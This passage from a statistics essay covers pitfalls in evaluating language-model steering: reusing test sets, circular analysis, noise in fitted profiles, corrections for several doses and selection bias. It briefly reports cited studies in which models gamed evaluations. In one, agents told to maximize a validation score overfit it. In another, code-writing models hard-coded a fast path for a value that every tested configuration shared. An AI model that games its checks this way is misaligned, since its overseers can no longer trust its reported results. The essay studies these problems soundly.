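These are worst cases, and the harm in practice has mostly been smaller. By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers against the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years. Recht and colleagues collected new images for both that year, and accuracy dropped by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet. But according to the summary in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), differences between the old and new images largely explain the drops, and the models kept their ranking. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings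 in more than a hundred competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

Fregonara and colleagues then measured the effect of a single search directly. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, two for images and three for text. In each run, they drew 30 random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and trained a model with each. They picked the best model by its score on a separate validation set, then picked again by score on the test set. The difference in test accuracy between the two picks is the inflation from tuning on the test set.

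The inflation was statistically significant for every architecture on every benchmark, but it was smaller than the run-to-run variation in 20 of the 24 cases in the main text and 15 of the 16 further cases in the appendix. This variation includes the effect of new data splits as well as retraining. On CIFAR-10 the inflation was only 0.08 to 0.18 points, and in nearly half the runs both methods picked the same settings. The rankings of the architectures were identical on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of close neighbours swapped places.

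Fregonara and colleagues used random search, which doesn't use earlier results to decide what to try next. Their study therefore measures the effect of picking the best of 30, but not the effect of adapting the method to earlier results. They say that methods which learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives a possible explanation for why adaptive searches overfit so little. The researchers suspected that successful strategies in machine learning are short lists of familiar choices, which can contain little information about the peculiarities of a test set. To test this, they had an AI agent improve a model by trial and error, using scores on a validation set. A second agent condensed the first agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (word fragments), and a third tried to reproduce the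 result from only that prompt and the training data. The third agent's result was within 5% of the original, or better, in 38 of 41 cases. On all eight datasets, an agent told only whether each model beat the previous best did about as well as one that saw full scores.

Results could also fail the test. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. None of those 38 results could be reproduced from a short prompt.

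Two other papers from 2026 are less reassuring. The Ladder's protection relies on a single ranking, in which new records are rare. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) considers benchmarks with several criteria that users can weight as they like, so many more submissions count as best under some weighting. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow with $\log k$ to stay reliable over $k$ submissions. Once the number of criteria is of order $\log k$, the test set has to grow with $\sqrt{k}$, as it does when each question can depend on all the earlier answers.

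Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language model benchmarks. The attacker created thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, and combined the promising rules by majority vote. When the attacker got feedback only on submissions that set a new overall record, the final combination came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. This rose to 95.2% when the attacker also saw scores on each part of the benchmark for every rule that no earlier submission clearly beat. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

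*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) describes language models that wrote programs for graphics processors and revised them after detailed feedback on speed and correctness. Of 53 programs that became clearly faster in the tested configurations, 16 did not keep the gain in a configuration outside the search. One ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting program in the tested configurations but 0.90 times as fast in the new one, because the model had written a special fast path for a value that all the tested configurations shared. Gallego judged two of the 16 failures harmless because the hardware had no speed left to gain. The new configurations differed in kind from the tested ones, so this is a harder test than new tasks from the same population.

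### From large benchmarks to 60 tasks

The reassuring studies used far more data than a screen does. Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 validation examples for each dataset. For an agent that gets one-bit feedback and makes up to 50 attempts and seven improvements, their guarantee has a margin of 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. With 60 tasks, the same formula gives margins of 22 and 43 points. These are upper limits, and actual errors are usually much smaller, but a guarantee that wide can't show whether a 6-point effect is real.

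The study by Fregonara and colleagues also found more inflation on small test sets. On RTE, a text benchmark with test sets of only about 500 examples, the inflation was between 1.3 and 2.8 points. If inflation grows in proportion to the standard error, it would be about 4 to 8 points with 60 examples. This extrapolation is crude, and it is based on a search over 30 settings instead of four doses, but the estimated inflation is as large as the gain at dose 2.

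The finding that rankings survive is less reassuring for a screen, because it depends on every model getting the same treatment, so that inflation raises all the scores by about the same amount. Fregonara and colleagues note that a model tuned on the test set has an advantage over one that isn't. In a screen, the baseline arm is fixed, but the team can choose the dose and the measure that make the difference from it look largest, so any inflation adds directly to the estimated effect.

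The team adapted its method only once, and two looks give much less opportunity to fit the tasks than thousands of submissions do. If it changed its measure for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as a bug in the scoring code, the new measure may hardly depend on the first result, but readers can't tell from the p-value why the team made the change.

The benchmark studies also kept the scoring rule fixed while the models changed. To rise on the leaderboard, an image classifier has to label more test images correctly, and most ways of doing that also help with other images. In the invented example, the team changes the scoring rule while the model and the doses stay the same, so it can find a larger effect even if the replies are no more candid.

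## Fitting the profile on separate development replies

When the team in the invented example changed its measure, it took the precaution of fitting the new profile on 200 development replies and keeping those replies out of the scoring. This prevents the serious error of fitting a measure to some replies and then using the same replies to show that it detects something.

### Fitting and scoring the same replies

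Take two groups of $n$ replies with no real difference between them. Each reply is a list of $d$ text features, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The profile is the direction from one group's average to the other's. On any single feature, the two averages differ by chance, with a variance of $1/n + 1/n = 2/n$. Added up over all features, the squared distance between the averages comes to about $2d/n$. Along the fitted direction, the replies within a group still have a standard deviation of about 1, so the groups appear to be

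$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}}$$

standard deviations apart. With 50 features and 50 replies per group, that is 1.4, and someone who used the profile to sort these 100 replies into their groups would get about 76% right. On new replies the expected distance is zero and the expected accuracy is 50%. (Correlated features count as fewer than $d$.)

The team would make this error in a screen if it defined its profile as the direction from the baseline replies to the dose 2 replies and then scored those same replies. With 50 features and 60 tasks, a dose with no effect would appear to gain 1.29 standard deviations. In the invented example that is 20 points, with a standard error of 2.83, for a z-score of 7.1. Adding tasks would shrink the false gain and its standard error together, so the z-score would stay at about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features.

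Methods that choose their weights to separate the groups fit noise even more closely. A flat boundary in $n-1$ dimensions can perfectly split up to $n$ points, whatever their labels, unless the points line up in some special way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding a separating direction, and it completely separated 500 positive from 500 negative activations, even for a behaviour that steering barely affected. But Braun measured the separation on the activations used for fitting, and each has 4,096 dimensions, so some direction would have separated them under any labels. The degree of separation, which Braun was comparing, still differed between behaviours.

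### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Neuroscientists call this error circular analysis, or double dipping, and they argued publicly about it in 2009. A functional MRI scanner records activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers usually report on a subset of voxels, which they often choose by looking for the effect they want to report.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that the error can remain even when a classifier is trained and tested on separate data. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scanner runs to select voxels that responded differently between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. The classifier identified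 both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with more than 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when the researchers replaced the brain data with random numbers.

The classifier was not trained on the even runs, but the selection step had already used them, so that step kept voxels whose noise happened to agree between odd and even runs. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, the faulty analysis had made both the kind of judgement and the kind of object seem decodable. With the corrected selection, accuracy for the kind of judgement fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant.

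A strict threshold for selection doesn't solve the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B. They located it by comparing A with a third condition, correcting properly for testing many voxels. The region's response to A appeared significantly stronger than its response to B in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the 5 expected by chance, because the selection had favoured voxels where noise happened to raise the measured response to A. Of 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis of this kind, though the researchers did not think all 57 were wrong in their main claims.

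In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) estimated that the highest correlation one should expect between brain scans and personality questionnaires is about 0.74, because both measures are unreliable. Many papers reported higher correlations. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers how they had calculated them. Of the 53 teams that replied, 28 had selected voxels that correlated with the questionnaire and then reported the correlation in those voxels.

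To show how easily this works, Vul and colleagues correlated the temperature on Adak Island in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The stocks that passed their threshold had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature.

Researchers agreed less about how much of the damage circularity had caused. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, accepted that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed the combination of small samples and strict thresholds, because in a small sample only an exaggerated correlation can pass a strict threshold. Whichever the cause, separate data would remove the exaggeration from the estimate, but a small study would still miss most real effects.

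An analysis can be circular even without a fitted direction. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons that show no average change after a manipulation. When the researchers then split the neurons by their activity beforehand, the quiet ones seem to have become more active. These neurons were quiet partly by chance, so their activity would have moved back towards the average anyway. In the same way, a team that finds no overall effect and then sorts its 60 tasks by baseline score can wrongly conclude that steering helps on the tasks where the model did badly. This analysis would be circular even if the profile came from separate replies.

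### Separate replies to the same tasks

Fitting the profile on separate development replies keeps it from being fitted to the evaluation replies, but it does not make a reused evaluation task new, because new replies to that task still reflect its peculiarities.

One remedy that Vul and colleagues recommend has the same limit. They suggest using half of the scanner runs to choose voxels and the other half to measure the correlation. The scanner's noise is then independent between the halves, but both halves come from the same people. If the anxious ones among ten volunteers happen to have a more active patch of cortex, both halves will show it, and ten other volunteers might not.

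Suppose the team again fits its profile from baseline to dose 2, but uses one set of replies to the 60 tasks for fitting and a new set for scoring. The dose has no average effect on any feature in the population of tasks. Because both sets come from the same tasks, their results on each feature have a correlation $\rho$. The expected false z-score is then $\rho\sqrt{d}$, instead of the $\sqrt{d}$ expected when the same replies are used for both steps. With 50 features and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1.4, and the test is significantly positive about 29% of the time, against 2.5% if the development replies come from other tasks. With a correlation of 0.75, the false z-score is 5.3 and the test is almost always positive, even though none of the scored replies were used to fit the profile.

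The profile in the invented example is safer because it contrasts candid with evasive replies. If the candid development replies come mostly from some tasks and the evasive ones from others, the profile will partly describe topics. This mainly makes it less sensitive, since every arm has the same topics and they cancel out of the differences from baseline. The contrast is no longer safer if the team collects its candid examples from the steered model and its evasive ones from the baseline, because the profile then describes whatever steering does to a reply.

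In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, a study of language models as judges, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) separate new data on previously used items from data on new items. They repeated an earlier study on the same items with a better-balanced order of calls, which they describe as a check on the effect of call order rather than on transfer to new tasks. For their main test, they used 102 items that shared neither source nor prompt with the earlier studies.

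### Other links between development and evaluation

Development replies can come from entirely different tasks and still share something with the evaluation, most likely the judge. This judge, often a language model, labels the development replies as candid or evasive. If it is biased towards long replies, the profile will be too. When the team checks the profile against the judge's ratings of the evaluation replies, the two may agree very closely because they share that bias.

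Changing the judge's instructions may weaken the link. Usami and colleagues treat a judge as a configuration made up of the model, its prompt template, its rubric and the code that reads its verdict. In one of their configurations, the judge picked the reply labelled as better in 82% of pairs under a neutral rubric and in 59% under a strict rubric, with ties under the strict rubric counted as misses. The same model can evidently produce quite different labels, but a new rubric does not guarantee that a preference for long replies is gone.

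The team also has to choose settings that the fitting procedure doesn't determine, such as which features to count, which layer of the model to read if the profile uses activations, and whether to take a difference of averages or train a classifier. If the first look at the 60 tasks influenced these choices, fitting the profile on separate replies can't remove that influence. Often nobody can reconstruct the order of events. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they lose track of which came first.

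Cross-validation can't repair this either. It divides the data into parts, fits on all but one, scores the remaining part, and repeats until every part has been scored. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that the whole selection process has to run again each time without the part being scored. A computer can do that for a feature search, but the team can't remake its decision to distrust its first measure as if it had seen only 48 of the 60 tasks.

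The subtlest link is knowledge of what the tasks are like. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies developers who prepare their models for a type of test without using any test data. The paper compares 56 language models on two benchmarks, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. After the researchers gave every model the same additional training on similar questions, the lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

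Memorized questions were probably not the main reason for the lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant advantage in the usual format, where the model's answer is the continuation to which it assigns the highest probability. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models came out well ahead, apparently because they had learned to handle the format. Some developers had also chosen their training data mixture based on benchmark results, which the researchers count as implicit training on the test task. They regard such preparation as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, as long as comparisons account for it.

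A team that wrote its own 60 tasks has this kind of knowledge when it writes its development prompts. If the tasks are all short questions about medicine, it will probably write more of them and end up with a profile fitted to candour in short medical answers. The gain at dose 2 may then be larger than it would be with the same profile on other prompts. Equal preparation makes a ranking of models fairer, but it doesn't help here because every arm already gets the same profile. The team has to test other kinds of prompts to find out whether the gain extends to them.

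### The error in the profile itself

Even with perfectly separate development data, the fitted direction is only an estimate. Suppose candid and evasive replies really do differ, and their averages lie $\delta$ standard deviations apart along some true direction. The fitted difference consists of this real part and the chance part from before, which has a squared length of about $2d/n$ and points in no particular direction. The cosine of the angle between the fitted and the true direction, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are unrelated, is therefore about

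$$\cos\theta = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2d/n}}$$

With a true distance of 1 and $d = n = 50$, this is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. The table gives the distances between the groups for 50 features and different numbers of replies.

| Replies per group | Fitting data, no true difference | Fitting data, true distance 1 | New replies, true distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
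| 500 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

The last column is also the cosine. When the true distance is 1 standard deviation and each group has 50 replies, the profile seems to separate the groups by 1.73 standard deviations but separates new replies by only 0.58.

As a result, the profile shows only a fraction of a real gain in candour, which makes the screen less sensitive. It also responds to changes unrelated to candour, by amounts that depend on which development replies the team happened to collect. For example, a dose may make replies longer and more formal, and a chance component of the profile may raise their scores for that.

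A standard error over tasks doesn't include this error, because all tasks and doses share the same profile. With 6,000 tasks, the team would know very precisely how much dose 2 moves replies along a slightly wrong direction. If all four doses make replies longer, the same error in the profile can produce a gain for each of them, and they can look as if they confirm each other.

Suppose the 200 development replies are half candid and half evasive, with 50 features and a true distance of 1. The cosine is then 0.71. Suppose also that dose 2 leaves candour alone but shifts other properties of the replies by 2 standard deviations in total. The profile would turn this shift into a gain or loss of typically 3.1 points, depending on the draw of development replies. Combining this with the standard error of 2.83 points over tasks gives a standard error of 4.2 points, which raises the p-value for dose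 2's gain of 6 points from 0.034 to about 0.16. A smaller side effect would raise it less. The team can ignore this added error if it claims only that dose 2 raises the score on this particular profile, but it presumably wants to make a claim about candour.

### Refitting on resampled replies

The team can estimate this error without generating any new replies. It draws 200 replies at random from its 200 development replies, with replacement and within each group, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It fits a new profile on them, scores the evaluation replies again and records the gain at each dose. After a few hundred repetitions, the spread of the gains shows how much the result depends on the draw of development replies. If dose 2 gains 6 points with one profile and loses 1 point with the next, its p-value is weak evidence of a gain.

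If the 200 replies are ten answers to each of 20 prompts, the team should draw whole prompts rather than individual replies, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. Treating them as independent is a common error called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

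Resampling makes the profile look somewhat better than it is. All the refits draw on the same 200 replies, so they share the same chance variation. In the case above, this makes the spread about a fifth too small. The similarity of the refitted directions is even more misleading. With 50 features and 50 replies per group, a refit has a cosine of about 0.71 with the original direction even if there is no true difference between the groups.

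Splitting the development replies into two halves and fitting a direction on each avoids the overlap. If the groups don't differ, the two directions have an expected cosine of zero. If their cosine is $c$, the direction fitted on all the replies has a cosine of about $\sqrt{2c/(1+c)}$ with the true direction. For $d = n = 50$ and a true distance of 1, $c$ would be only about 0.2, which gives 0.58 again. A single split is noisy, so the team would average over many.

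Braun did a similar check on steering vectors, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. He compared vectors fitted on random subsets with one fitted on all 500 pairs of examples. With 100 pairs, the cosine was above 0.9 for most behaviours. This figure is slightly raised because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs. A cosine of 0.9 with the 500-pair vector corresponds to about 0.87 with the direction that unlimited examples of the same kind would give. Behaviours that steering affected more reliably also tended to need fewer examples.

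The kind of example made a much larger difference. Braun fitted vectors for the same behaviours with seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they contained an instruction, worked examples or an answer already filled in. The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, a spread that resampling within one type of prompt would not have shown.

These very different vectors had similar average effects when used for steering, and no prompt type was clearly the best. But with every type, steering pushed between 29% and 43% of the test questions in the wrong direction, and the type partly determined which ones. Similar average effects are therefore weak grounds for concluding that profiles with such different directions would also agree as measures. A team can test this by fitting a second profile on development replies from another template and checking whether dose 2 still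 comes out ahead.

### What gets refitted on held-out prompts

Researchers often say they tested an intervention on held-out prompts when they fitted only part of it on separate data. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Its interventions act on a few sites inside a model. Each site has a direction and a strength, and a single dose scales all the strengths. In one set of experiments, each multiple-choice question has two versions with the correct answer in different positions, and the intervention is meant to make the model treat one version like the other.

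Zhang chose the sites on training questions and tested them on separate evaluation questions. He obtained the directions in two ways, either as an average over the training questions or from the model's activations on the two versions of the evaluation question being tested.

| Fitted on the evaluation questions | Result on those questions |
|---|---|
| Directions and strengths | 0.992 of the intended change in humanities, 0.987 in science subjects |
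| Directions only | Target met in 8 of 8 runs, for two of three methods of choosing sites |
| Dose only | 7 or 8 of 48 targets reached |
| Nothing | 0.021 of the intended change in humanities, 0.024 in science subjects |

The rows come from different experiments with different criteria, so only large differences between them are informative. The two methods that met the target in all eight runs met it in none when the directions came from the training questions. Adjusting the dose alone achieved almost nothing, since 3 to 6 of the 48 targets were already within tolerance before any intervention. When the directions came from the evaluation questions, 38 to 47 of the 48 were within tolerance after the dose was adjusted.

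Only the last row describes what would happen to a user's next question, because nobody has a second version of that question from which to compute directions. If a paper reported only the first row, it would be true that its sites were chosen on separate data, and readers would expect an almost perfect intervention. Zhang reports both rows and points out the difference. He calls the experiments exploratory, and they are small. The first and last rows come from four runs, and the other rows come from runs of 24 questions each, half of them used for fitting.

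A frozen intervention can come close to its target on average. When Zhang steered a small model towards positive sentiment with directions from the training prompts, two of his methods achieved about 94% of the intended average change on new prompts. But the standard deviation between runs was more than 50 percentage points, and no run met the target prompt by prompt. An average over tasks can therefore be close to the target even when the effects on individual tasks are far from it.

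## Comparing several doses with a baseline without adjustment

Even with fresh tasks and a perfect profile, the p-value of 0.034 for dose 2 would be too low. The team compared four doses with the baseline without favouring one beforehand, so it would have treated a gain of 6 points at any of them as its lead. The p-value is the probability of a difference that large arising by chance at one particular dose, which is lower than the probability of it arising at at least one of the four.

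### Four chances of a false positive

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests when no effect exists. A single test at the 5% level avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. If four tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is therefore

$$1 - 0.95^4 = 0.185$$

The four comparisons in a dose sweep are not independent, because they all use the same baseline. If the baseline arm scores 2 points too low by chance, every dose appears to gain an extra 2 points. In the invented example, the baseline's variance of 4 is part of every difference. Each difference has a variance of 8, so any two differences have a correlation of 4/8 = 0.5. This correlation lowers the familywise error rate to 15.6%.

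Neighbouring doses may also be correlated because they push the model in the same direction with slightly different force, so a set of tasks that happens to favour one dose will tend to favour the next. If this raised the correlation to 0.8, the rate would be about 11%. It would fall to 5% only if all four doses always gave the same result.

When tests are correlated, fewer screens have a false positive, but those that do are more likely to have more than one. With a correlation of 0.5, if one dose shows a significant gain by chance, any other dose also does about 18% of the time, compared with 2.5% if the tests were independent. Two significant doses are therefore weaker evidence than two significant results from independent tests.

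### Bonferroni, Holm and Dunnett

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests or, equivalently, multiplies each p-value by that number. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the correction works however the tests are correlated. For dose 2, it gives a p-value of 4 × 0.034 = 0.136.

Holm's method is less strict if more than one dose works. The team sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/4 (0.0125), the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the smallest p-value, 0.034, is above 0.0125, so the team stops there and no comparison is significant.

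Neither method uses the fact that the comparisons share a baseline. Charles Dunnett calculated thresholds for this case in 1955. For four doses and large, equal arms, his two-sided threshold is z = 2.44.

| Method | z needed | Gain needed (points) | p for dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.96 | 5.5 | 0.034 |
| Bonferroni, or Holm's first step | 2.50 | 7.1 | 0.136 |
| Dunnett | 2.44 | 6.9 | 0.11 |

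Dose 2 has a z-score of 2.12 and fails every adjusted test. Dunnett's interval for its gain runs from −0.9 to +12.9 points. If the team had decided beforehand to look only for gains, it could have used a one-sided Dunnett's test, but dose 2 would still have narrowly failed, with a p-value of 0.055.

Dunnett's table assumes a correlation of 0.5. When the correlation is higher, the threshold is stricter than necessary, and Bonferroni's is stricter still. For small evaluations in which all conditions share the same tasks, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf method, which estimates the correlation by resampling the data. He advises it only for 30 or more tasks because it's unstable with fewer. The other method he recommends, Shaffer's, gains power when every condition is compared with every other, since some combinations of equal and unequal conditions are then logically impossible. Comparisons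 with a single baseline have no such restrictions, so Shaffer's method gives the same result as Holm's.

### The false discovery rate

All these methods are meant to prevent even one false positive, which is a harsh standard for a sweep of thousands of comparisons, where a few mistakes may do little damage. A looser standard is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that a team declares significant.

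The usual way to control it comes from Benjamini and Hochberg. The team sorts its $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank $i$ at which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the share of false positives it will tolerate. It then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for common kinds of positive correlation.

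*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) controls the false discovery rate at 5% in its map of how steering towards one behaviour affects others. With 67 behaviours, each model has 67 × 66 = 4,422 possible side effects. If none existed, unadjusted tests at the 5% level would still produce about 221 false positives. A Bonferroni correction would require p-values below about 0.00001. Controlling the false discovery rate is a reasonable compromise because the map is meant to show overall patterns.

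But the 5% is an average over the whole list. Results that barely made the list are false more often, so someone who picks out a single result can't assume it has a 5% chance of being false.

In a sweep of four doses where only one looks promising, controlling the false discovery rate offers little advantage over Bonferroni. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/4 under either method.

### What the order of the doses adds

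So far, every method would give the same answer if someone shuffled the doses. Yet the doses have an order, and a real effect of steering should usually follow some curve. A trend test uses this. It gives the baseline and the four doses the weights −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and adds up the weighted scores. In the invented example the sum is

$$-2(0) - 1(1) + 0(6) + 1(2) + 2(0) = 1$$

with a standard error of $2\sqrt{10} = 6.3$, so z is only 0.16. If the gains had been +1.5, +3, +4.5 and +6 instead, z would be 2.37 and p 0.018. No dose in that sweep would pass Dunnett's threshold, and its best gain is no larger than dose 2's, but the steady rise across all the doses would be significant. The trend test is also a single test and needs no adjustment.

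In fixed-sequence testing, the team decides beforehand in which order to test the doses, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first one that isn't significant. It can make a false claim only if it gets a false positive on the first ineffective dose it reaches, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Here, a team that starts with the strongest dose, as drug trials often do, stops immediately because dose 4 gained nothing. A team that starts with the weakest dose also stops immediately. Dose 2 would pass only in a sequence that begins with it, and the team would have had to choose that sequence before seeing the scores.

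Bretz, Pinheiro and Branson designed MCP-Mod in 2005 for drug trials in which nobody knows the shape of the curve. The team lists several plausible shapes in advance. For each one it computes the set of weights that would detect that shape best, and it compares the largest resulting z-score with a threshold that allows for the number of shapes and their similarity. If a shape passes, the team fits a curve to the data and uses it to estimate the best dose. These are the z-scores for four possible shapes in the invented example:

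| Expected shape (baseline, then doses 1 to 4) | z |
|---|---|
| Steady rise: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.16 |
| Same gain at every dose: 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.01 |
| Peak at dose 2: 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 2.33 |
| Peak at dose 3: 0, 1, 2, 3, 1.5 | 1.23 |

A team that had listed the first three shapes in advance would get an adjusted p-value of about 0.05 for the peak at dose 2. A team that had listed a peak at dose 3 instead would find nothing close to significant. If that second team added the peak at dose 2 to its list after looking at the scores, the threshold would no longer control the error rate.

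### An isolated peak

The gains of +1, +6, +2 and 0 could mean that dose 2 is the right strength, because weaker steering does too little and stronger steering damages the text. It is also possible that none of the four doses has any effect and dose 2 scored well by chance.

Peaks of the first kind do occur. In *Model vs. User* (2026), which steers models towards particular values in conversation, one model shifted by 0.75 at a strength of 3 but by only 0.36 at a strength of 5, where its text was much less coherent. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that the effect on two of its five traits, autonomy and deference, grew with the dose until it suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, medium doses made performance worse and high doses produced a new, stable behaviour. For the remaining two traits, stronger steering only suppressed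 the usual behaviour.

The measured effect can also keep rising while the quality of the text declines. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. The target score rose with steering strength for every type, but the score for fluency and format dropped at high strengths. The paper's plots connect the points with a line only where the fluency and format score stays above 4.0.

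The curves may be simpler at moderate doses. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found only minor departures from a straight line within the range of strengths calibrated for each behaviour. If the team's doses lie in such a range, a jump from +1 to +6 and back to +2 would be surprising, and chance would be the more likely explanation.

The team can check whether damaged text explains why the gain disappears at doses 3 and 4 by rating the coherence of the replies. Coherent replies would rule out that explanation. If the replies are incoherent, the scores at those doses mean little, and the only evidence for dose 2 is its own 6-point gain, since the +1 at dose 1 is uninformative.

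The scores alone can't show whether the peak at dose 2 is real. Dose 2 beat the average of its two neighbours by 4.5 points (standard error 2.45), which gives an unadjusted p-value of 0.066, but nobody would have singled out this comparison before seeing the peak. A test for any difference among the four doses gives a p-value of 0.16.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers models away from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and compares the dose-response curves with those of ten random vectors. On one of its two models, the effect moved outside the range of the random vectors at a strength of 1,000 and was furthest outside it at 2,000, the strength the researchers had already chosen using tuning data. Unlike a comparison with the baseline alone, this control accounts for the possibility that pushing a model in any direction may change its scores. Even so, a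 vector no better than random would beat all ten random ones at a given dose one time in 11, and would do so more often at one or more doses in a sweep.

### Fitting a curve to a steering sweep

Pinto fitted a full curve to his sweeps, using a four-parameter logistic. This is an S-shaped curve, also used in drug research, whose parameters are the level at low doses, the level at high doses, the midpoint and the steepness. His main result is how far the midpoint moves when a model works as an agent instead of chatting. He fitted a curve only if a sweep had at least five doses, the largest dose was at least four times the smallest, and the midpoint fell between them. Only one of the 25 pairs of sweeps in the data from his earlier work met these conditions. The invented example would not meet them either, because it has only four doses.

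The estimated shift had the same direction with all five types of curve, but its size varied by up to a factor of three. The logistic curve fitted best in only one of five cases. The choice of doses could decide whether a result was significant. In one model, the 95% interval for the shift was +0.78 to +1.27 with all doses. When Pinto left out the highest doses, where the gap between the agent and chat results was no larger than with random directions, the interval became −0.03 to +1.59, which includes zero.

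Pinto also marks when he planned each analysis. He registered most of them before the data existed, and labels others as post hoc or "post-data". He calls one a pre-specified analysis of already public data, because he had seen a preview of the result before he wrote the plan. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) test whether vision-language models refuse more harmless requests when the user attaches a blank image. They label every table as a primary test, a replication, a scan for choosing models or an exploratory follow-up, and mark significance only for results within the declared families of tests. One of their results, a rise of 10 points with a p-value of 0.021, was 9 points with a p-value of 0.064 in a larger sweep, and they now treat that model as showing almost no effect.

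### How much the best dose overstates its gain

An adjusted p-value helps assess whether chance could have produced the best dose's lead over the baseline, but it doesn't correct the size of that lead. The lead is too large on average because the dose was selected for having the best result. The amount of this overstatement is called the selection effect.

Suppose the baseline and all four doses have the same true score. Each arm's measured score then differs from it by a random error with a standard error of $s$. The chance that all four errors stay below $x$ standard errors is $\Phi(x)^4$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, so the largest of them has the density $4\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^3$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Its average is

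$$s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 4x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^3\,dx = 1.03\,s$$

The team did not choose the baseline for its score, so the baseline's error averages zero. If none of the four doses has any effect, the highest-scoring dose therefore leads the baseline by an average of 1.03 standard errors of a single arm's score, or about 2.1 points in the invented example.

The same formula with $k$ in place of 4 and $k-1$ in place of 3 gives the selection effect for any number of arms. The effect grows slowly, to 1.42 standard errors for eight arms and 2.16 for 40, the number of combinations in Arawjo's example of eight models and five prompts. If the arms' errors have a correlation of $r$, the effect is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, because errors shared by all the arms don't change which one comes out best. The effect is also smaller if one dose is much better than the rest, since that dose would come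 out best anyway.

Bonferroni's correction raises the p-value for dose 2 from 0.034 to 0.136 but leaves the estimate at 6 points. Subtracting the selection effect lowers the estimate to 3.9 points, which would be the right correction on average if the doses were equally good. A follow-up test designed to detect a gain of 6 points 80% of the time would detect a gain of 3.9 points less than half the time.

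Estimates that pass a significance threshold are also too high on average, even when only one dose is tested. A dose with a true gain of 3 points would show an average gain of 7.1 points in the screens where it passed the 5.5-point threshold.

Pinto notes a possible case of selection in Agarwal's (2026) study of transferring steering vectors between models. The method had a win rate of 71% when the best strength was chosen for each pair of models, and an average effect of −0.004 at a fixed strength. These figures measure different things, and Pinto does not estimate how much of the contrast comes from choosing the best strength, because Agarwal does not report the necessary variances. But Pinto points out that selection alone makes the largest of several noisy estimates too high.

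### The case against adjusting

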